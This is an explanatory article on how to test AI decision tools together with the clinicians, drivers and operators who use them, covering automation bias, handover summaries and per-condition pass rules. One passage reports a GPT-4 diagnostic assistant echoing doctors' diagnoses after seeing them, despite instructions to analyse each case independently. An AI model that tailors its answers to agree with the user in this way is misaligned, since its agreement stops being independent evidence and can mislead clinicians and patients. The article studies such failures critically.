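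The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of them. Each clinician saw three cases without the tool, then six with it. The tool scored each of the three conditions separately. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every score. For the others, the tool hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. To make this a little more realistic, the researchers also hid some right predictions, so about 11% of the hidden predictions were right.

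The results below cover only the conditions on which the researchers had marked the tool's prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No tool | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions that clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians without the tool failed to treat 31 of every 100 conditions that patients had, compared with 42 for clinicians who knew that the tool had withheld its prediction. In these patients, a missed treatment may well do more harm than an unnecessary one.

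Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. A clinician may take a missing pneumonia score to mean that the patient doesn't have pneumonia, although everyone in this group had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean that. Or the conditions with a visible score may come to mind more easily. If the screen shows that heart failure is likely but gives no score for pneumonia, a clinician might treat only the heart failure.

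Clinicians who had used such tools before missed 2 points more with withholding than without the tool, compared with 13 points more for those who hadn't. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so practice with the tools may not explain the difference. The cases without the tool always came first, so tiredness may account for part of the rise in missed conditions, which was almost the same in both groups.

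The experiment gave withholding a large advantage, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real tool would have to rely on its own confidence, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide more right ones. The risk–coverage curve, which tracks a tool's error rate as it answers more cases, also doesn't show what people do with the cases it declines. A hospital that uses the curve to set an abstention threshold should check how its staff handle those cases.

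### Reasons can persuade without helping

In an early test, a 2023 vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. This was discouraging because explanations ought to help. A doctor can check a step of an argument more easily than a verdict given without reasons.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of written advice from GPT-4, now an old model. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group got no advice. The others saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

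| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(Each range covers advice with right explanations and advice with wrong ones.) Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically clear. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists judge the advice. It does look much safer than the list of five, but radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with almost no explanation rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning.

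The quality of the reasoning also made little difference. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the reasoning behind it was sound and 94.0% when it was faulty. If they had been checking the reasoning, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was faulty.

Much of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. But this check also removed the cases where the advice could have made the most difference, and radiologists still did better with the reasoning in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right. The step-by-step advice was wrong on only four of the 20 cases, so the study provides very little evidence about how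 radiologists respond to bad reasoning.

The list of five did worst, even though it looks most like what doctors learn to do. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a machine can fail. That research suggests that a longer list seems more complete and makes people less likely to think of what it leaves out. Siddique has the same worry about engineers who start from a language model's list of hazards.

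Heatmaps and citations can persuade people to trust an AI tool's answers without good reason. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to a tool's diagnoses, both right and wrong, by colouring the parts of an image that influenced the tool. In another study, people said they trusted answers more when they came with citations, even if the researchers had picked the citations at random.

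### Advice before or after the person's own answer

A hospital can also delay the tool's advice until the doctor has committed to an answer, so that she has her own answer to compare with it. Designers call a step like this cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can accept advice. Other versions make the user wait, or require a reason before the user changes an answer.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. In one group, the AI gave its view first. In the other, doctors answered using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise their answers after that. Both groups could see a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

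Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they saw the AI second and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (plausible range −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was too small to detect a gap that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). When doctors saw the AI second, scores on those two items rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

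These results favour showing advice early, but Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors or report right and wrong advice separately, so we can't tell which order better protects people from wrong advice. The AI alone scored 87–90%, so most of the advice the doctors saw was good. In such a trial, an order that makes people follow the AI more will look better. In research described by Columbia University, people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, which suggests that showing advice early could do more harm when the tool is wrong.

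Asking the doctor first also affected the AI. In a sample of cases where the AI had seen the doctor's answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it hadn't seen them. This happened even though the system had been told to analyse each case independently. If a tool has read the doctor's answer, its agreement is weak evidence that she is right. A supplier could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and showing its answer only after the doctor has given hers.

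In some trials, doctors who answered before seeing the model's answer seldom switched from a right answer to a wrong one. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) describes such switches as rare. But GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its top three in 77.1% of its answers, while unaided clinicians did so in only 37.2% of theirs. As in the lung pathology trial, the switches may have been rare only because clinicians were seldom right when the model was wrong.

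The CORA study used two forcing steps: doctors had to answer first, then rate every source before changing their answer. They still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. The study can't show whether they would have given up more without those steps. Asking "does this passage support the answer?" may be too easy a check. Doctors could instead be required to point to the sentence that rules out their own answer, which a passage that is merely on topic wouldn't contain.

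### How to test a signal

Testers can start without users by counting how often the signal appears on right and on wrong answers. If a tool shows a green light on 90% of both, there is no reason to test the light with users. For citations, a few experts who don't know the right answers can rate whether each source supports the tool's answer.

If the signal does differ, the next step is to randomise it. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. In a hospital, the source that supports a wrong answer could be an old edition of the guideline. In a law firm, the source that only matches the topic could be a real judgment on the same subject that doesn't decide the point. Lawyers may not respond as the dermatologists did, so the firm would learn something new whatever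 the result.

It also helps to include a group that sees a meaningless version of the signal, such as confidence figures shuffled between cases. If shuffled figures change people's decisions as much as real ones do, people are responding to the display rather than to the information in it.

Testers should report right-advice and wrong-advice cases separately, because an average can't distinguish these results:

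| People accept right advice | People reject wrong advice | What the signal did |
|---|---|---|
| More often | More often | Helped them tell the two apart |
| More often | Less often | Made the tool more persuasive |
| Less often | More often | Made them doubt everything |

The second result can raise average accuracy when the tool is usually right, and the third can raise it when the tool is often wrong. Either can then do harm if the tool's error rate changes.

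To measure RSR to within about 10 points either way, testers need roughly 100 decisions in which the person was right and the tool wrong, and more if each person contributes several. In the CORA study, 48 of the 736 decisions were of this kind. At that rate, testers would need about 1,500 decisions for each version of the signal. Planting errors reduces that total, but some of the test should use the tool's own mistakes, because the signal may work only on planted errors.

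In a test of the head-injury tool, half of the doctors might see "low risk" and the other half "low risk, no medication list received". Both groups would get some patients who take a blood thinner that isn't in their record and some who take none. The testers would count how many doctors in each group ask about medication, how many patients on blood thinners get a scan, and how many of the other patients get an unnecessary scan.

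## Handover: taking over a case or task with little time and partial information

The doctor who sent the man with the head injury home had taken over his case ten minutes earlier, with six other patients waiting. "Handover pressure" is a working term, not an established one, for taking over with little time, a high workload and partial information, as she did. It arises when a machine hands a task back to a person, as when a car prompts its driver to take the wheel or an alarm brings a doctor to a bedside. It also arises when one person passes a case to another through a machine-written summary.

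People can fail in either situation without any automation bias. A driver who completely distrusts her car still needs a few seconds to see what is in the road. If a doctor gets ten sepsis alerts in an hour and each takes ten minutes to check, she can check only six, even if she doubts all ten. A doctor who reads a tidy summary may have time to check it but nothing to indicate that it leaves something out. Training people to be more sceptical of AI won't give them more time or the missing information.

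### How long a driver needs

A driver who has stopped steering soon loses track of the road. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, describe this as reduced situation awareness, which is the ability to notice what is there, understand it and predict what will happen next. A driver who looks up from a film may see brake lights at once but take longer to realise that her lane is closed and that a lorry is about to fill the gap beside her.

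Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the situation it can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and cites an analysis of 520 cases in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72.

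Averages are misleading here too, because some drivers take much longer than the rest. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 take 2 seconds and the other ten take 8. The mean is only 2.6 seconds, but if the car reaches the obstacle in 7 seconds, ten drivers won't have touched the controls by then.

Experiments have given drivers very different amounts of time to take over from an automated car. In *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, a truck stood 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 metres a second, which left 4 seconds. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers could sleep, and the simulated car gave them 30 seconds before it stopped by itself. Another study tested 45 seconds, which elderly drivers preferred to 15. Researchers most often allow distracted drivers 7 seconds, but studies in Liang and colleagues'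 review suggest that this leaves drivers with poor awareness and may be too short for most people in real traffic.

The review proposes setting the budget separately for each takeover:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to steer or brake properly, and it allows for errors in the prediction. In the studies the review compares, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Those recommendations rest on different criteria, from crash rates to how comfortable elderly drivers felt, so the average is only a rough guide. Beyond a certain point, a longer budget doesn't improve safety, and drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

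Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, note that reaction time and eyes on the road only weakly predict how well a driver controls the car after taking over. In a study of 41 drivers, they tested a model that keeps updating its estimates of how accurately the driver judges distances, how strongly the driver reacts to approaching objects and how delayed the driver's actions are. It predicted more of the dangerous takeovers, and did so earlier, than models that didn't adapt to the driver. A car with such a model could keep helping the driver after handing over control.

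Evidence is mixed on whether busy drivers take over less well. Azimi and colleagues had drivers in a simulator respond to a pedestrian or a crash ahead while they did nothing else, held a conversation or did a memory task. The type of hazard mattered most. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to crashes than to pedestrians, and the side tasks had less effect on how they handled the car. A longer manoeuvre isn't always worse, since a driver may have to wait for the pedestrian to move. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), some earlier studies found that mental load had no effect on takeover time, while others found that it delayed steering but not braking.

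### Air France Flight 447

Extra time does little to help someone who can't work out what is wrong. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot relies on those readings, so it disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand, at night, at about 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its July 2012 final report.

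One co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and slowed until its wings no longer gave enough lift, a condition called a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The speed readings were valid again within about a minute, and the captain returned to the cockpit after about a minute and a half. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

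The crew had many times longer to respond than the drivers in the experiments, but their information was partial and confusing. No cockpit display clearly showed that the speed readings disagreed. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data behind the stall warning, and the warning stopped. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The investigators also pointed to the crew's surprise and lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, so a better display might not have been enough.

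The accident began when the autopilot's inputs failed and it stopped working, leaving the pilots with the same failed inputs. The autopilot had given no wrong advice, so automation bias didn't start the accident. Although an autopilot isn't an assistive AI tool, a doctor is in a similar position when a decision tool abstains because the laboratory feed is down, and she gets the case back without the laboratory results. It would help her to see which data are missing and which are still good.

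### What AI-written handover notes leave out

When one person hands a case to another through a summary, there is often no alarm. Suppose the man with the head injury had told the triage nurse that he took a blood thinner, and she had typed it into her notes. If the AI summary left it out, the next doctor would know no more than in the original case, even though the fact was two clicks away.

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2, now a very old model, to write the notes that accompany patients from a New York emergency department to a ward. Three emergency physicians compared its notes with doctors' notes for 50 patients and rated how much harm each fault could do if nobody corrected it. In 13 of the 150 ratings of the AI's notes (8.7%), they judged that missing information could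 cause a significant safety event, and in 11 they judged that faulty logic could. They didn't rate either fault that severely in any of the doctors' notes. They judged that the five pieces of invented content in the AI's notes posed little or no risk.

The AI's notes scored higher than the doctors' on automatic measures. On a standard measure of how many two-word sequences a note shares with a reference note, the AI's notes scored 0.322 and the doctors' 0.088. Doctors lose points on this measure for writing in shorthand and for adding things they know that aren't in the source notes. The AI had also learned from notes prepared in the same way as the reference notes. A hospital shouldn't treat such a score as evidence that a summary is complete. However, a doctor's written note is a demanding comparison, since emergency departments often hand patients over by word of mouth.

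A supplier's high accuracy figure can also hide frequent errors. DIHI, a health innovation group at Duke University, built a tool that writes shift summaries for a heart and lung intensive care unit. DIHI reports that 98.4% of 8,924 outputs passed a manual factual check. The outputs covered 23 measures for each of 97 cases, over four runs. If each measure fails 1.6% of the time and the failures are independent, about 31% of summaries contain at least one error (1 − 0.984²³). The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, but it could still be far above 1.6%.

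Jalilian, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, tested a tool that listens to a handover from the operating theatre to intensive care and fills in a 38-item checklist. Two clinicians read five scripted handovers aloud. The tool's notes contained errors in all five cases, 18 in total, and the most common type was a wrong entry. Twenty trainees then tried both the tool and a paper checklist in simulated handovers. Their workload ratings didn't differ clearly between the two. On average they leaned towards agreeing that they could tell accurate from inaccurate content (3.8 out of 5), but this is a self-rating, not a measured detection rate. The tool also lists the checklist items that nobody mentioned, a feature other summaries could copy.

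Most of this research evaluates the text rather than what its reader does with it. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians compare one-sentence summaries by AI and by doctors for 99 visits, without telling them which was which. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in AI summaries of 100 visits. Reviewers in such studies know that their job is to find faults, whereas a doctor who has just come on shift is trying to treat a patient.

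### When a narrow request hides a dangerous finding

A summary can also omit something important because of the wording of the request. Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases for *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Each described a nodule (a small spot on the lung) and an unrelated danger, such as trapped air that can stop the heart. When Shin asked four language models for all significant findings, they mentioned the danger almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the danger in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

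The models usually did the nodule work-up properly, so they would have scored well on a test of that task alone. Larger or newer models weren't reliably better at mentioning the danger. In a subset of 24 cases, GPT-5 never mentioned it in its usable answers to the narrow requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever did, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83–96% of cases. Opus did so even when told not to.

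Another of Shin's instructions was to report the nodule and nothing else. All four of the original models then left out every danger, but it is fair to say they were only doing as they were told. That defence is less convincing for the work-up instruction, because a radiologist who gave it to a colleague would still expect to hear about trapped air. People make this mistake too. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 eye specialists missed signs of iron poisoning after being asked to rule out a melanoma.

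The shortest answers left out the most. Answers to a single question about the nodule averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open request, and almost never mentioned the danger. This is worrying for handover notes, which are deliberately short. But length can't be the whole explanation. When Shin added more questions about the nodule, the answers grew longer and the Claude models began to mention the danger again, but the OpenAI models still didn't.

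A second model can catch many of these omissions. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original case descriptions and GPT-4o mini's narrow reports, and asked it to flag any critical finding that was missing. It found all 24. In 24 other cases with no critical finding, it raised three false alerts, which would add to a busy doctor's work. The cases were a few lines long and stated the danger in words, so the danger was much easier to find than it would be in a long hospital record. Language models marked the answers, with spot checks by Shin, and no radiologist reviewed them.

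### The referral chatbot trial

If doctors relied heavily on machine-written summaries, their own notes might start to resemble them. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for this in a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients, chosen at random, talked to a chatbot before seeing the specialist, some with help from staff. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a referral report with possible diagnoses and tests. For the other patients, the specialist got only their age and sex.

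Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes with those who hadn't used it. Specialists also rated the reports as much more helpful than the information they usually get, which is the patient's age and sex. The researchers then trained a program to tell from a patient's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot. Using 876 notes, it did no better than chance (P = 0.81). They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

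The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the trial was designed to prevent that. Doctors read the report on the patient's phone, so they couldn't paste it into their notes, and they spent about 15 seconds on it. About a quarter to a third of the entries the researchers wanted to compare were blank. The program also looked for general differences between two sets of notes, so it would probably miss cases where a doctor occasionally accepted a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot or didn't ask a question because the report seemed complete.

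The trial included no planted errors or omissions, so it can't show how often doctors would have caught one. The report did shorten consultations by more than a minute. Doctors may have saved that time by not repeating the chatbot's questions, but they may also have lost time in which they would have found out what it had missed.

### A test with a time limit

The studies described here support some common beliefs about handover much better than others.

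| Belief | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some people need far longer than average to take over | Shown in driving |
| A higher workload makes takeovers worse | Mixed results in driving |
| AI summaries leave out facts that matter | Shown for an old model with real patients and for newer ones with invented cases |
| Doctors who receive a summary miss what it leaves out | Assumed |
| Doctors miss more when they are rushed or interrupted | Assumed |
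| Access to the full record makes up for a poor summary | Assumed |

A hospital can test the three assumptions with seeded errors, here facts that testers deliberately leave out of a summary:

1. Testers write a realistic case with a full record, in which one fact decides what the doctor should do.
2. They have the tool summarise the record, then remove that fact and leave no visible gap.
3. Each doctor gets the summary, the full record, a colleague to phone and a time limit.
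4. After one minute, someone interrupts with a question about another patient.
5. Software logs each page the doctor opens, and an observer notes each question and when the doctor asks it.
6. Other doctors get the same case with a complete summary, to show how many would have acted correctly anyway.

Each doctor should also see several cases with complete summaries, or they will soon learn to expect a gap in every one. *PADA-AD Test*, a standard test of takeovers in automated driving, added more, and more varied, distractor scenarios after its first trial. Complete summaries also show how often doctors waste time looking for a gap that isn't there.

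The detection rate is

cases where the doctor notices the missing fact ÷ cases where testers removed it

and the recovery rate is

cases where the doctor takes the right action in time ÷ cases where testers removed the fact

Testers should report the full distribution of detection times, since an average could hide a few very slow doctors. The log of pages and questions helps explain the failures. Suppose that of 100 doctors given the head-injury case, 40 open the triage notes, 30 notice the blood thinner there and 24 order a scan before time runs out. Most of the failures are the 60 doctors who never opened the notes, and a link to them from the summary might help. If 90 had opened the notes and only 30 had noticed the blood thinner, the hospital would do better to change how the notes display medication.

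Testers should vary the time limit and the workload separately. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment with three levels of traffic and three side tasks, but drivers always had 7 seconds to take over, so it can't show the effect of a longer time limit. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) describes a better design. Each driver faced eight events covering every combination of an easy or hard memory task, light or heavy oncoming traffic, and 4 or 7 seconds' notice, in an order that varied between drivers.

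In a hospital, the same approach could give recovery rates like these invented ones:

| | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No other patients waiting | 40% | 70% |
| Six other patients waiting | 35% | 45% |

A test that compared only the quiet ten-minute handover with the busy three-minute one would show recovery dropping from 70% to 35%, but not which change caused the drop. The full table shows that either remedy alone would help a rushed doctor on a busy shift only slightly. Seven more minutes would raise recovery from 35% to 45%, and relieving her of her other patients would raise it to 40%. Doing both would raise it to 70%, so this hospital would need both longer handovers and more staff.

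The main difficulty is finding enough doctors. A doctor who has found one omission will look harder for the next, so each doctor can face only one or two. Estimating a recovery rate with reasonable precision takes roughly 100 responses, so each cell of the table needs about 100 doctors if each faces one omission. A single hospital could start with the two extreme cells and add the others only if the recovery rates in those two differ.

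The same test would suit a power station or chemical plant. *Shift Handover*, an unsourced web page about nuclear control rooms, suggests using AI summaries to supplement the conversation between outgoing and incoming operators, but it reports no trials. On a training simulator, testers could give incoming operators a summary that omits the fact that the last shift disabled a pump's automatic cut-out for maintenance. They would then count how many operators find this in the log, or ask the outgoing crew about it, before starting the pump.

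## Testing people and tool together, and deciding whether to release

Even a hospital that tests its head-injury tool and its doctors separately won't know how often the doctors would send home a patient like the man who hit his head, because that depends on what rushed doctors do with the tool's errors. Joint Activity Testing, which engineers at Ohio State University have developed since 2020, measures this directly. Testers choose cases on which the tool does well, poorly and very badly, and people work through them with the tool.

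### The nurse study

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published a large test of people and an AI tool together in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses acted as staff monitoring patients remotely. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations marking the relevant data, both, or neither.

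*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants performed 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages express the change in a nurse's concern as a share of the gap between nurses' average concern for emergency patients and for other patients without AI. They are not shares of cases. Suppose unaided nurses give emergency patients an average concern of 7 and other patients 3, a gap of 4 points. A prediction that raises concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 9.4 improves performance by 60%. A misleading prediction that lowers it from 7 to 3 makes performance 100% worse, leaving the nurse no more worried about this patient than about the average non-emergency patient, and if performance worsens by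 more than 100%, she is less worried about the emergency patient.

Nurses got some cases wrong when the algorithm gave them a misleading prediction, even though unaided nurses found the same cases easy. Nurses and an algorithm with different strengths therefore may not cover for each other's mistakes. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data contradicted the prediction. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

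The researchers conclude from this that testers should, at a minimum, evaluate people and AI together, and do so across the full range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025).

The study is stronger evidence for both requirements than for any forecast about a real ward. Students made up 97% of the participants. AI Frontiers reports that years of experience don't reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes, but in the 2023 mammography experiment the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others. The ten cases were also chosen, so they can't show how often misleading predictions occur, and the 96–120% figure describes the worst conditions rather than a typical shift. Participants rated their concern rather than acting on it, and a nurse who rates her concern at 3 might still check on the patient.

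The researchers accept that their method is slow and expensive and takes a lot of expertise. They also say that testing AI together with people is currently the only reliable way to predict its effects in practice. That claim may be too strong, since the nurse study took place in a simulation.

### When failures combine

Joint tests are also needed because a missing fact, a confident answer and a rushed user can do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. In this invented example, all the patients need a scan. The tool wrongly rates 3% of them "low risk" when their records are complete and 40% when the medication list is missing. Doctors miss 30% of the tool's errors on a quiet shift and 70% on a busy one. The table gives the share of patients who go home without a scan.

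| | Quiet shift | Busy shift |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| No medication list | 12% | 28% |

Testers who varied one thing at a time would find that a missing list adds 11.1 percentage points and a busy shift adds 1.2. Adding both to the starting figure of 0.9% predicts 13.2%, less than half the true 28%. The busy shift seemed to do little harm because the tool made few errors on complete records, so the doctors had few to miss.

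Displaying a high confidence score could make this worse. If the screen also shows "96% confident", and busy doctors take that as a reason not to ask about medication, they might miss 90% of the errors. Then 36% of these patients would go home.

Nobody can test every combination, since five weaknesses, each present or absent, already give 32. It makes sense to test each weakness alone and then add the combinations that are likely in practice. For instance, late lists and busy shifts may both be more common at night.

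### A grid with a pass rule for every cell

Here is a small test plan for the head-injury tool, with invented results. In each row, 100 doctors see several patients, one of whom needs a scan. The testers seed errors in every row except the first, and they count how many doctors order that scan in time.

| Condition | Seeded error | Also record | Pass if scans reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
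| Complete record, quiet shift | None | Time taken | 95% | 98% |
| Old guideline in the store | Old paragraph says no scan | Who opens the source | 85% | 88% |
| Medication list missing | Blood thinner deleted | Who asks about pills | 85% | 87% |
| Patient over 85 | Estimate changed to "low risk" | Harmful reversals | 85% | 90% |
| Three-minute handover | Blood thinner left out of summary | Pages opened | 75% | 80% |
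| List missing, "96% confident", three-minute handover | Blood thinner deleted | Who asks about pills | 75% | 43% |

Doctors could pass by scanning everyone, so in every row the rate of unnecessary scans must also be no more than 5 points above the rate among doctors without the tool.

The average result is 81%, so a hospital that required an average of 80% would release the tool, even though more than half of the patients in the last row go home without a scan. Weighting the rows by how often they occur would make this failure even harder to see, because the last combination is probably rare. The tool fails if each row has to meet its own requirement.

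To find out why, the hospital still needs results for the last row from doctors working without the tool. If 60% of them order the scan, the tool is making things worse. If only 40% do, the tool isn't the cause, and the hospital should look at its handovers.

When each row has its own pass rule, a good tool is more likely to fail somewhere by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of the six rows through bad luck, and the rows are independent, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one. A bad tool can also pass by luck. With 100 doctors, the 87% result in the third row is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 79% to 92%, so that pass could be due to chance. Testers should decide in advance how to treat borderline results, for example by rerunning the row with new doctors and pooling both sets.

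Engineers can apply the same principle to designs. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), Tan divides the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units of work, each with its own rule for accepting a result. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses looked good too, but they didn't pass because there was too little evidence that they would stay the same in a more finely divided calculation. The question went to an engineer's judgement. An overall score would have let the geometry's perfect result make up for the missing evidence. Tan ran this single demonstration himself and doesn't claim it proves the structure safe.

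### What no failures in 100 trials shows

Suppose the supplier changes the display, and all 100 doctors in the last row now order the scan. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

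| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 100 trials without a failure, a failure rate of one in 40 is still quite possible. A single failure in 100 trials raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7%. Tan notes that the trials must be independent and the rule under test must stay fixed. The count therefore restarts from zero after a supplier's update.

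Repeated cases break the assumption of independence. Ten versions of one patient's story, with a different age or hobby in each, are not ten separate chances to find a fault. If the tool handles the original correctly, it will probably handle most of the copies. A common correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of versions of each case and r is the correlation between their results. In the medical benchmark described below, r was between 0.5 and 0.85. With 30 cases in ten versions each, 300 trials then carry about as much information as 35 to 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to somewhere between 5% and 9%. This is only a rough guide, because the correction suits averages better than rare failures and the correlation could be different for another tool.

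Using the same testers again has a similar effect. Ten doctors could provide 300 trials by seeing 30 patients each. But if every doctor either always asks about medication or never does, the test has sampled only ten people's habits. If none of the ten fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 26%.

### Scoring errors by severity

NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice, weights each error by the harm it could do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026, *First, do NOHARM*) built it from 100 questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists electronically, with ten variants of each. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Scores of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, and 7 and 3 for mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed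 on it.

A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. The main score combines two shares:

Precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all rated actions recommended

Recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all appropriate actions

Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A patient might need seven actions: a scan whose omission could do severe harm, two actions of moderate importance and four of mild importance. A tool that recommends everything except the scan covers 6 of the 7, or 86%, but its weighted recall is (16 + 4) ÷ 44, or 45%.

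The researchers chose these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of models. The weights aren't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and 24 mild errors still count as much as one severe error. A hospital should therefore also look at the share of cases with a severe error, which the researchers report separately.

That share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the 20 main language models and four clinical retrieval tools, and the retrieval tools had the lowest rates. A plan of doing nothing would have scored 37%. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, in which the tool left out something the patient needed.

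The automatic grader was strict and often marked an omission when a model implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The researchers caution that the percentages come from a scoring scheme applied to selected cases and aren't rates of harm to real patients.

Wu and colleagues also tested people with a tool. In April 2026, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they could also chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. A computer balanced the order, and the same grader marked all 606 plans.

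Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but they still scored below many of the models working alone. They averaged only 1.8 messages in the cases where they used the assistant, and their plans often left out its good recommendations. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above the assistant's. This suggests that the physicians and the assistant each made good recommendations that the other missed.

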